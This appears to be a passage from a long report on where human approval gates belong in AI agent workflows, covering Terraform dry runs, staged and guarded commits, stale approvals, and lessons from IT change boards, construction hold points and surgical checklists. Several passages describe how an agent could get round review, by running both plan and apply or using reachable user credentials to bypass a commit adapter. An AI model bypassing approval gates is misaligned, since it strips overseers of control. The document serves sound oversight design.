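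In a five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each of the others 85% or 90% of the time. If step 1 is correct, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. It skips the check after step 4 because the last two steps are reliable enough to check together.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

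The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The runs being compared all contained a planted mistake, and extra checks can only add time when there is nothing to find. The model also used a high agent error rate, between 7% and 12.5% per step, at which only about a third of runs would finish without a mistake. The experiment didn't test a check after every step, so it doesn't show how the model's schedule compares with uniform review.

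Still, the objection is right that reversible work needs some checking. It doesn't follow that every reversible step needs a gate, because one check can cover many steps. Suppose the employee looks at the subscription agent's work once, after 48 of its 96 reversible steps. At 1% per step, the chance that at least one has gone wrong is

1 − 0.99^48 ≈ 0.383

A careful $10 check with a 50% chance of catching the problem pays for itself if catching the problem there saves more than about $52 of rework. Checking the 48 steps separately would cost $480. The agent can keep working on the copy while she checks, and if she finds a mistake ten steps later, the company loses only those ten steps. Software can do part of the check by comparing totals.

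The model accounts only for time, so a company can't use its schedule to decide where to guard against irreversible harm. A reliable agent that deletes files would get few checks, even if nobody could restore the files. Zhou and colleagues suggest future research on mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

Accumulated mistakes also make the gates at the irreversible steps more valuable. The worked example gave the card charges a 1% chance of being wrong, which assumes that earlier tests had caught any mistake in the prices. Suppose one in ten of the agent's earlier mistakes gets past those tests and ends up in the charges. The chance that the charges are wrong is then about 10%, and a careful gate there is worth almost $1,000 instead of $90. The employee can catch such mistakes only if the approval screen lets her compare the charges with the original price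 list, since the agent may have accurately copied a price that was already wrong.

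## How do dry runs and staged commits put the decision before the irreversible step?

Dry runs and staged commits reorder the work so that an agent finishes the reversible steps, asks for approval, and starts the irreversible steps only if a person approves. Suppose the subscription company's agent took one customer at a time, fixing the price, charging the card and sending the email. If the employee spotted a fault at customer 300, up to 299 people would already have paid a wrong price. The agent could instead fix every price, list every charge and draft every email, then stop so that she can review the whole result while the company can still discard it.

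The step at which prepared work takes effect outside the workflow is called the commit step. (Git uses the same word for saving a change, which needn't affect anyone else.) *Cordon* (2026), which treats an agent's work as a transaction, writes the conditions for committing as a formula:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

A transaction may commit only if it satisfies the constraints set by the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. Its external effects, such as emails, must also still be staged, or held back, and the system must still be able to restore the local state. If the transaction fails this check, the system discards the local changes and never sends the emails. Once the emails are sent, they can only be audited and compensated for.

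### A dry run with Terraform

A dry run reports what a step would do without doing it. HashiCorp's Terraform, a program companies use to manage servers, databases and networks, has a dry run built in. An engineer writes down what should exist, and Terraform calculates the changes needed to get there from what exists now.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the systems, compares it with the engineer's description, and lists the changes that would make them match. It doesn't make any of them. A person reads the list, and a second command, `terraform apply`, makes the changes.

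For each item, the plan shows the values before and after, and whether Terraform would create it, change it, destroy it, or destroy it and build a replacement. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer changes one secret value. Terraform can't update the item that uses the value, so the plan ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." The item in the tutorial is only a randomly generated name, but if it were a database, the number of items to destroy would be the most important part of the plan.

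A Terraform plan omits some values. It marks those that don't exist yet, such as a new server's address, as "known after apply". It also hides secrets, so a reviewer can see that a password will change but not whether the new one is right.

The engineer can save the plan to a file, and Terraform will then make only the changes in that file. Without a saved file, `terraform apply` creates a new plan and normally asks someone to approve it. If a company turns off that approval step, Terraform may carry out a plan nobody has read, even if someone read a similar one earlier. HashiCorp recommends automatic approval only for systems that aren't critical.

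HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing a saved plan file to Terraform counts as approval, so Terraform carries out the plan without prompting for confirmation, even when it deletes something. A company that saves plans therefore has to put the human review between `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`. If an agent can run both commands, it can skip the review.

The company can prevent this by keeping the credentials needed to apply changes away from the agent. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* mentions that a team can create the plan with read-only credentials, which let the agent rehearse a change but not make it. But Terraform can't check whether the credentials for planning and applying reach the same account, so someone has to make sure the reviewer isn't reading a plan for the test systems.

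### When things change before the plan runs

A plan can go out of date while it waits for approval. Terraform keeps a record of the systems it manages and gives each new version of the record a higher number. A reply on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that a saved plan stores the number of the version it was based on. If the latest number is different when someone applies the plan, Terraform will not run it.

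If two engineers each have a plan waiting, applying one makes the other stale. HashiCorp recommends having only one plan outstanding at a time.

This test compares versions of Terraform's own record, so it would probably miss a change somebody made to a server by hand after the plan was ready. HashiCorp advises preventing changes outside the pipeline and approving runs promptly. The risk is greater in some set-ups of its hosted service that can't apply a saved plan. In those, Terraform makes a new plan after the review, which may include changes that nobody reviewed.

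The test can also reject a plan because of a difference that doesn't matter. Another forum reply, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, suggests printing the old plan and a fresh one, then comparing the two texts. The reviewer could then concentrate on the differences.

### What a dry run cannot show

A dry run of the company's email could list every recipient and show the exact text. It couldn't show that 200 customers will cancel after reading it, or that a bank will decline a card, because those reactions haven't happened yet. A staged release provides that evidence, but only by sending the email to some customers.

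A dry run can also leave out effects that the software has no information about. For example, a preview of the PocketOS deletion based only on the agent's request would have left out the loss of the backups and might have made the reviewer more confident.

Even a complete and accurate preview can describe the wrong action, so the employee still needs the original price list to check the charges.

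### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit is a standard database method for getting several systems to commit together. In the first phase, a coordinator sends each system a prepare request. Each system does everything short of making its change final, saves enough information to finish later even if it crashes, and replies yes or no. In the second phase, the coordinator tells all the systems to commit if every reply was yes, and to abort otherwise.

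A human refusal point fits naturally between the prepare and commit phases. The company's customer database, billing software and mailing software could all prepare their changes, and the employee would then approve or refuse the commit.

A system that has answered yes can't withdraw that answer on its own. It usually has to keep the affected records locked until the coordinator replies, and if the coordinator crashes before replying, they may stay locked. Software can often answer in milliseconds, but the employee may be at lunch for an hour, and customers couldn't update their addresses in the meantime. It's better to prepare the changes in a copy, leave the live records unlocked, and check just before the commit that nothing important has changed.

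Many outside services don't have a prepare phase. An ordinary email server, for example, just sends the message. Card payments come closer, since a shop can often place a hold on the money and collect it later. But even preparing the charge has an effect, because the hold reduces what the customer can spend.

### Sagas and the point of no return

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which applies older database ideas to agents, notes that long transactions can cause severe slowdowns. The saga, with its paired compensating steps, avoids them by committing each step as it goes. Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced it in 1987. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes what happens if step *j* fails. The system runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order:

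*C*(*j* − 1), *C*(*j* − 2), …, *C*(1)

Suppose the company moves a subscriber to a new plan, places a hold on her card and then fails to create the invoice. It would release the hold first and then move her back to the old plan.

But she may already have seen the new plan in her account. The *saga pattern* entry in arc42's online software architecture reference notes that compensation can't remove what others have already observed. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* adds that a compensating step can itself fail and leave the systems inconsistent. The risk grows if a language model has to work out the compensation during the failure. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises *SagaLLM* for relying on a model to do this, because the model may invent a step that doesn't work.

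Later descriptions of the saga add a pivot, the step after which the workflow can only go forward. Microsoft divides the other steps into compensable ones, which come before the pivot, and retryable ones, which come after it. The system can safely repeat a retryable step until it succeeds.

For the subscription company, a sensible order is to publish the prices, email the customers, charge the cards and delete the old records. Publishing is the pivot, because once customers have seen the new prices, the company can't quietly go back to the old ones. The emails and charges that follow should be retryable, so that if the payment service fails halfway through, the software can continue without charging anyone twice.

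### Placing the gate between the evidence and the pivot

A gate's value depends on when it comes. Before the agent starts, the employee can prevent a mistake without any loss, but she has only a description of the job to judge. She may have more evidence after the pivot, but stopping then no longer prevents most of the loss.

The gate formula shows the effect. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost $20,000, and that each review costs $10. The chances of catching the mistake and the losses after a refusal are assumptions:

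| When the employee decides | Chance she catches the mistake | Loss if she refuses | Value of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | 10% | $0 | $10 |
| After the reversible work, before the pivot | 50% | $10 | $90 |
| After the pivot | 60% | $15,000 | $20 |

The gate therefore belongs after the evidence exists and before the irreversible step, at a point where stopping leaves everything consistent. Consistency matters even when the work is reversible. If the agent stopped after the billing software had switched to the corrected records but before the mailing software had, the two would be using different customer records.

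By this rule, the employee should see the price list, the email and the list of charges together before the prices go out. If she saw only the price list and objected to the email the next day, the website would show prices that existing subscribers hadn't heard about. Separate gates before the email and the charges are still useful, because something may have changed since the first review. But if she refuses at either gate, the company may have to make a public correction.

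Deleting the old records should still wait for the next billing run. If the employee refuses at that point, the company keeps both sets of records.

### When nobody answers

The software should treat a lack of response as a refusal, as IMDA recommends. Terraform's apply command works this way. If a company disables the command's prompts without approving the plan another way, the command fails and changes nothing.

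Terraform's hosted service can also have an outside system check a run. According to HashiCorp's 2022 documentation, the check counted as failed if that system didn't return a result within ten minutes. A failed mandatory check stopped the run, while a failed advisory check only produced a warning. A company that wants a refusal point therefore needs a mandatory check.

Treating silence as a no works well before the pivot, because the prepared work can wait and nobody outside has seen it. After the pivot, the same rule can leave the job half done. For example, the employee might go home after the new prices are online but before anyone has approved the email. A workflow should wait for a person after the pivot only if it can safely stay paused at that point.

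Prepared work also shouldn't wait indefinitely for approval. If the agent asks on Friday evening, the request should expire before Monday, and the agent should rebuild the list of charges from the current records. If a step has a deadline, such as a legally required renewal notice, the agent should ask early and the company should name a second person who can answer.

### Guarded commits

The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues lets software enforce this kind of gate. Its one precondition is that the agent must not hold the credential for the irreversible action. At the subscription company, a small program called the commit adapter would hold the key to the payment service. The agent could send the adapter a request to charge the cards but couldn't charge them itself.

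A company could arrange this with short-lived keys that work for one transaction, network rules that block the agent from reaching the payment service, or a sandbox that hides the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's credentials are within reach. An agent with that access could bypass the adapter.

When the employee decides, the software records her decision and the evidence she saw in a ledger whose entries can't be changed. The adapter checks four conditions before it charges any cards.

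1. Every route to the charges passes through a suitable gate. Suppose ordinary renewals go to the employee, foreign-currency renewals go to a finance manager, and retries of declined cards go straight to payment. A validator would reject this workflow because the retries have no gate. The adapter also checks which route the run actually took, so the employee's approval can't cover a charge that needed the manager's. The route comes from the surrounding software's records, never from the language model.

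2. The approval uses the same version of the company's policy, and the same starting point in the ledger, as the current run. If the employee approved some charges last week under old rules, that approval alone can't authorise a run that started under new ones.

3. The adapter charges exactly the list that she approved. The ledger stores a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a decimal point moves after she says yes, the fingerprints no longer match and the adapter refuses. She can also edit the list, for example by removing one customer. The ledger then stores fingerprints of the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter uses only the result.

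4. Any reused or automatic decision meets its own rules. Suppose the employee approved an identical list last month. The software may reuse her decision only if the policy and the relevant facts are the same and her authority is still valid. It also has to write a new ledger entry that leads back to her original decision. If the company lets a rule approve some charges automatically, the checks that the rule requires must have passed.

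If any condition fails, no card is charged. A missing or invalid approval can go back to the employee as a new request, while a faulty route goes back to the validator.

The third condition protects only what is in the file. If the list said "charge everyone the current price", the price could change without changing the fingerprint, so the list has to contain the actual amounts.

An approved action can still fail halfway. If the payment service stops responding, the adapter resends the request with the same identifying code so that the service can detect the duplicate. Whether this prevents a double charge depends on how the service handles the code.

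### What the replayed records show

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of past human decisions, covering 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 machine translations for Wikimedia's translation tool, and 1,447 writing suggestions. They converted the records into ledger entries and checked whether the stored files could reproduce the original fingerprints. All 252,386 records that included a file passed.

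That shows a ledger can preserve what people reviewed. It doesn't show that the adapter would have stopped a bad action, because no agent was trying to carry one out. The researchers also gave the validator 999 made-up workflows, some with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate, or a gate on only some of the routes. The validator made no mistakes, but the researchers had written the workflows and chosen the faults themselves.

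The records also showed how often the software could have reused an earlier decision:

| Kind of work | Reviews avoided by reuse | Reused decisions that differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | About 4% |
| Translations | 16.8% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

Situations almost never repeated in code review. They often did in writing, but people frequently chose differently the second time, so an earlier approval may be a poor guide when a decision depends on taste.

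An automatic rule did worse. It approved short translations from low-risk subjects if they passed simple checks, and it disagreed with the recorded human decision in about 63% of the additional cases it handled. However, the ledger made the disagreements traceable to that rule.

Nobody has reported using the full design in a working company. The study didn't compare it with existing protections for code changes, test whether an agent could get around the adapter, or measure any harm prevented. The records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers had to invent it for their tests. They acknowledge that the adapter can establish that somebody approved the charges, but not that the approval was right.

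### Approvals that go stale

None of the four conditions requires the adapter to check whether the customers' accounts have changed since a new approval. A subscriber might cancel at one o'clock, after the employee approves the list but before the agent charges the customers on it. The fingerprint would still match because the list hasn't changed.

One solution is to cancel the approval whenever anything changes. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmless work this stops. They took 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access, and made another change just before each one took effect. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe, and others didn't matter.

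A check that refused after any change blocked all the operations that were still safe. A check on the version of the affected record blocked 80% of them, and a check on only the conditions that made the operation safe blocked none. For the card charges, this third kind of check would test whether each customer is still subscribed and still owes the listed amount, so a new phone number would not block the charge.

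The 80% depends on the mix of harmless changes in the test, so a real company would get a different figure. Still, the employee could get another request after every needless refusal.

All three checks stopped every unsafe operation covered by the conditions the researchers had specified. But the third check missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover. For example, the software wouldn't check whether a customer had disputed the last charge unless someone had included that condition.

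The check also has to be part of the write itself. When the software checked and then wrote in separate operations, 45.5% of its writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all, because the researchers always made their change between the two. The agent also shouldn't supply the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model gave a different number from the one it had seen, and some of these wrong numbers matched the new version and let unsafe changes through. This didn't happen when the surrounding software kept the number.

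An approval can also stop being valid even when the records haven't changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security faults that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

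The guarded-commit design can still allow the second kind of fault, because it uses the policy from the start of the run. If the company tightens its rules at noon, a run that began at eleven can still use the old ones. Santos-Grueiro would instead require the approval to be valid when the effect occurs, which seems safer for an irreversible step. The company could record the old version for its auditors and still refuse to proceed when there is a newer one.

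Software that checks separately for a valid approval and for the latest list can make charges that nobody currently approves. Suppose the employee approves Monday's list of charges, then approves a revised list on Tuesday but withdraws that second approval. The software would find that Monday's approval is valid and that Tuesday's list is the latest, so it could go on to charge Tuesday's list. Santos-Grueiro's method avoids this by requiring the approval to match the version.

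In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the fixes after their permission to publish had been withdrawn. The publishing service accepted all 12 changes when it checked only the code, and none when it also checked for a current approval. The approval check added less than a millisecond on average, so the delay is no reason to leave it out.

Conditions can also change without anyone editing a record. *Approved Too Late* (2026), which studies software that adjusts running systems, notes that earlier work usually puts a time limit on information or planned changes rather than on the approval. For example, an approval to shut down a spare server may be sound when traffic is low but wrong twenty minutes later. The company could set an expiry time on such approvals as well as checking the facts.

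### What the reviewer should see

People seem to look harder at a plan than at a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The 39% rate suggests that users aren't approving plans by reflex. A plan also explains what the commands are for, and refusing it wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

That doesn't prove that users catch more harm. They may reject a plan because they want a different approach or a smaller change. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than other users, and plans may contain more to object to. If one plan in 100 includes a harmful step, at least 38 of the 39 rejections must have another cause, and the harmful plan could easily be among the 61 that users approve. Even if users reject it, Claude may include the same step in its next version if nobody has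 pointed it out. To test whether users catch more harm in plans, someone would have to plant harmful steps in them, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts.

A Claude Code plan also differs from a saved Terraform plan because it is the model's description of its planned steps, and the commands that follow may not match it. Approving the plan is a good way to agree on the approach before work starts, but the company still needs a gate at the commit step, where the employee can see the actual charges.

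For a batch of 5,000 renewals at $12 each, with one misplaced decimal point, her screen could look like this:

| Question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What will happen? | 5,000 cards charged, $61,188 in total |
| What is unusual? | One charge of $1,200, where the original price list says $12 |
| What can't the company undo? | Refunds are possible, but they won't reverse overdraft fees |
| What is still unknown? | Which cards the banks will decline |
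| What happens after a no? | No card is charged, and the prepared list stays available |
| When does the approval expire? | At 5 p.m., or earlier if an amount or a subscription changes |

The total alone wouldn't help much, since $61,188 doesn't look very different from the expected $60,000. Listing the unusual charge separately saves her from having to find it among 4,999 ordinary ones. Software should calculate these lines from the list itself, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. She should also be able to open the full list, and the file she opens should be the one whose fingerprint goes into the ledger.

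Fuller screens helped the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but it is less clear which facts to show and in what order. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this an open problem, because a ledger records what reviewers saw and decided but not what they would have decided with a different screen. The company could test this by planting the same wrong charge in two versions of the screen and comparing how many reviewers refuse it.

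## What have selective gates achieved in IT, construction and surgery?

Selective gates have a mixed record in fields that used them long before AI agents. In one study, deaths after surgery fell by almost half when teams began pausing at three points to check their work against a checklist. In a much larger study of similar checklists, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Three routes for a change in IT

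IT departments already sort their work by risk. Under ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, a change to a live system takes one of three routes:

- A standard change is routine and low in risk, such as creating an account for a new employee. Managers approve the procedure once, and staff then follow it without asking each time.
- A normal change, such as moving the customer database to a new server, gets its own assessment before anyone makes it.
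- An emergency change can't wait, usually because something has already broken. A few people approve it quickly.

The larger normal changes often go to a change-advisory board, a group of technical and business staff that sometimes includes suppliers or customers. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that ITIL developed around big, infrequent changes, and that small ones were exceptions that bypassed the board.

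The FCA's *Implementing technology change* has figures on how such sorting works in practice. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019.

| Kind of change | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

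The firms were fairly good at identifying risky changes, since the ones they called major caused incidents more than twice as often as the rest. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the nearly 13,800 incidents, or 19%. Even a board that stopped every bad major change would have left four-fifths of the incidents to other safeguards, such as automated tests and a quick way to undo a change.

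The boards probably didn't come close to that. They approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The average firm in the sample made roughly 2,300 major changes, and nearly 90 of them caused an incident. The FCA suggests that many boards act more like flight control than a check on quality.

As with Claude Code's permission prompts, the approval rate alone proves little, since about 96% of major changes caused no incident. A board may also help without rejecting anything, because teams prepare more carefully for a meeting or drop weak proposals beforehand. Still, a board that refuses nothing in a year probably isn't catching many faults during its meetings.

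Emergency changes are checked less, yet they caused new incidents slightly less often than other changes. This may be because an incident was usually already open, so staff didn't record further problems as new incidents. Some firms labelled almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA links this to older technology, but people in a hurry also have a reason to choose a faster route with fewer checks. A company that gives its agent an emergency route should monitor how often the agent uses it.

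### Approval by people outside the team

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has used surveys to study whether outside approval makes changes safer. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) draws on answers from almost 1,000 people that year and over 31,000 across six years. Respondents estimated four things about the main application they worked on:

- how often their organisation released changes
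- how long a finished change took to reach users
- what share of changes caused a failure that someone had to fix
- how long it took to restore service after a failure

According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, organisations that required approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team delivered software more slowly. DORA found no evidence that a smaller share of changes failed when outside review was more formal.

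DORA's explanation is that approvals cause delay, so changes pile up and go out in larger batches. Suppose the subscription company's developers make ten changes a week and a board meets every two weeks. Twenty changes then go live together. If each has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that the release contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The company would expect the same number of faults if it released the changes one at a time. But when it releases twenty at once, its staff have to work out which one caused a fault, and they may have to withdraw nineteen good changes to remove the bad one. The employee's list of 5,000 card charges is also a large batch, but she can remove one wrong charge without touching the others.

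DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. It also recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and it lists putting every change through the same review process as a common mistake.

These results don't show that abolishing a board would be safe. Organisations may have set up boards because of bad outages, and DORA observes that they often respond to trouble by adding approvals. Size could also produce the pattern. Companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse in the 2019 survey, and DORA suspects this is due to both their heavy processes and their tightly connected systems, where one change can easily break something else. People who resent a slow board may also give gloomier estimates of everything else. The survey's stated 3% margin of error covers none of these problems. Even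 if boards don't reduce the share of changes that fail, some may prevent rare but very damaging failures, which would barely affect that percentage.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar pattern in the research firm's own data. Sending all changes to the board, whatever their risk, did not correlate with better availability or fewer failed changes, while effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. This is consistent with boards helping only when they concentrate on the right changes, but it is another correlation. The FCA, working partly from firms' change records, also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems.

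DORA has since studied AI in Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed about 5,000 people in June and July 2025, according to TechTarget. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI increased the amount of software that teams delivered but often reduced stability. According to a June 2026 DORA report described in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), testing and change approval become the bottlenecks once developers produce code much faster.

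A company that adds agents to its existing approval process increases the number of requests without adding any reviewers, and the review workload already seems to be growing. Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity* (2026) describes a survey of 700 developers and managers, 81% of whom said that developers had spent more time reviewing code since adopting AI tools. The figure calls for some caution because Harness, which ran the survey, sells software to such teams.

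### Hold points and witness points in construction

Builders often decide where to stop for inspection by looking at what the next piece of work will cover. Before a crew pours a concrete wall, an inspector can check whether the steel bars are the right size and in the right place. After the pour she can't see them, and a week later moving one means breaking up the wall.

A stage like this is often a hold point, beyond which work may not proceed until a named party consents. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, provides for hold points at nuclear plants in Criterion X of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, and uses much the same wording for spent fuel storage in 10 CFR 72.160. Consent has to come from the designated representative of the company that holds the licence or certificate. The inspector can't be the person who did the work, and where hold points are required, the company has to name them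 in the appropriate documents.

Engineers usually place hold points before work that would hide an earlier step or fix it in place, such as filling in a trench over a pipe or covering a weld with insulation. The clause on hold points doesn't specify this placement. Factories test a product before adding its casing for the same reason. The check also takes little extra work at that point, since everything the inspector needs to see is still exposed.

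At a witness point, the contractor must tell the inspector when the work will happen but may go ahead if the inspector doesn't come. This is like the email that goes out unless somebody objects within ten minutes. Only a hold point is a true refusal point, because there the contractor must wait if the inspector doesn't respond.

Witness points keep a crew from standing idle when an inspector is absent. They suit work that someone can check again afterwards, such as a pressure test that the contractor can repeat. The subscription company could use one when its agent moves the first few customers to the corrected records. The agent would announce at noon that it will move them at three, and go ahead even if the employee is busy, because the company can still switch those customers back. Deleting the old records needs a hold point because it would remove that option.

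When nobody can inspect the result directly, the NRC's rule requires the company to monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. Where either inspection or monitoring alone would be inadequate, the company must do both. NRC guidance also lets the regulator's own inspectors review records and the finished structure if they can't watch the construction. A company using AI faces the same problem when an agent produces a script too long for anyone to review properly. It can limit which tools and data the script may use, and treat a quick look at the code as a weak extra check.

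The case for hold points rests mostly on this physical logic, because nobody leaves half of a reactor's welds uninspected to compare failure rates. Hospitals, however, have compared patient outcomes before and after introducing pauses.

### The three pauses in surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points.

1. Before the anaesthetic, at least the nurse and the anaesthesia professional confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation, the part of the body and their consent. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.
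2. Before the first incision, everyone gives their name and role. The whole team confirms the patient, the place and the operation again, and discusses what could go wrong. They also check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed within the last hour and that the right scans are on display.
3. Before the patient leaves the operating room, the nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete and that any specimen has the right label. The team then goes over the main concerns for the patient's recovery.

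The first two pauses come just before steps the team can't undo, such as an incision that could be in the wrong knee. The third comes while the patient is still within reach, so the team can look for a missing sponge right away. A day later, it might first have to work out why the patient is ill.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for nearly every hospital that performed surgery in a province of over 13 million people.

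| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Source of the outcomes | Trained staff who followed each patient | Administrative health records |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

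The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the small measured drop was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later procedures. But a reduction as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

Neither study had a control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. It is also unclear how the checklist worked in the first study. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, which could explain much of the improvement. But one hospital was already doing all six for 94% of its patients, and although that figure hardly changed, its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and discussions may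 have helped there. The drop could also have been chance, or the staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study.

### Why Ontario saw so little benefit

The Ontario teams may have completed the checklist without paying attention to it. Hospitals there had to report how often they used it, and from July 2010 they reported using it at least 98% of the time. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically recorded whether the team had completed the list, but that record can't show whether anyone listened. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) includes remarks by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario study.

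Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, even though it was mandatory. The odds of death there fell sharply for patients whose checklist was complete and didn't fall for the others. This comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, however, because a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding heavily may well skip it, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

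Poor training is another possible explanation, since Ontario didn't require formal team training. But 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special programme or education to introduce the checklist. Training doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 cases in which hospitals combined the checklist with team training and coaching. Deaths stayed about the same, at 0.9% before and 1.0% after, although infections after bowel surgery fell by half.

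The eight-hospital study may have overestimated the effect. Its hospitals had volunteered, each had a local project leader, and staff used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms per hospital. People often perform better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the staff knew about the project either way. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure.

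The patients also differed. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were outpatient, compared with about 10% in the other study, and few people die after minor surgery whatever the team does. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Safety of surgery* assesses the meta-analyses, which pool many such studies. The meta-analyses consistently found fewer deaths and complications with the checklist, but most of the studies were observational and confidence in the results was critically low. Most plausibly, the pauses help when a team takes them seriously, and ordering every hospital to hold them achieves much less. A company that requires an approval before each irreversible step should expect the same. Like Ontario's records, its log could show that an employee answered every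 request without showing that she prevented anything.

### What carries over to agents

The placement of these gates carries over best to AI-assisted workflows. Surgical teams pause before the incision and builders pause before pouring concrete because these steps are hard to undo, and so is deleting the only copy of a database. The written list of hold points is also worth copying, because an agent or a hurried employee shouldn't be deciding in the middle of a job whether to stop.

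Software could also check much of what is on the surgical checklist for an agent. Whether a patient received antibiotics within the last hour is a factual question, like whether last night's backup exists. The software can block the next step until the answer is yes, which leaves the person to consider questions that need judgement, such as whether an email will upset customers.

The agent's speed is a bigger difficulty. A short pause adds little to a three-hour operation, and a building crew can often do other work while it waits for the inspector. An agent may finish its hundred steps in minutes, so waiting for even a prompt reply from the employee could take up most of the job's running time. The problem is worst at witness points, because a notice given two seconds before a step is no more useful than a log entry. The notice period has to be long enough for the employee to respond.

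The volume of decisions is an even harder problem. An average firm in the FCA's sample made about 35,000 changes a year, or 96 a day, and about six of those 96 were major. If the subscription company ran its agent ten times a day, the agent would reach 40 irreversible steps a day. One employee would have to decide on all 40, while a whole board shared the six or so major changes at the average firm. She could handle the charges as one list, but some of the other decisions would still need separate attention.

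The reviewer's distance from the work may matter most. In an operating room, the people who pause are the ones who will operate, and they can look at the patient. A building inspector hasn't done the work but knows the trade and can see the steel. A colleague who reviews code usually knows the system it belongs to. The employee who approves an agent's charges has done none of the preparation and knows about it mostly from a screen. Her position is more like that of the advisory board, whose members, DORA warns, may be too far from a change to understand what it will do.

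She also can't question the agent as she would a colleague. If a nurse asks a surgeon why the scan shows the other knee, the surgeon can look again and remember the consultation. An agent will answer too, but its explanation may not give the real reason for what it did. People may also work more carefully because they expect an inspection, but the company shouldn't count on an agent doing the same.

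Being separate from the work still has advantages. The NRC's rule requires it, and someone who didn't prepare the charges is less likely to repeat a mistake in them. But the employee also needs to see the work itself, as the inspector sees the steel. The company could have whoever set the new prices approve the charges, since that person would probably notice $1,200 in place of $12 without looking anything up.

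## What should decide which actions reach a person?

Under selective gating, something has to sort the agent's actions before a person sees any of them, and a harmful action that gets past the sorter runs without review. The subscription company's employee can't refuse a $1,200 charge that never appears on her screen. Her chance of stopping a harmful action is

*s* × *d*

where *s* is the chance that the sorter sends it to her and *d*, as before, is the chance that she refuses it. If the sorter sends her 80% of the harmful actions and she refuses half of those, she stops 40%.

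A fixed list, a rule based on whether the action can be undone, a second model that judges each request, or the agent itself can decide which actions reach a person.

### Fixed lists

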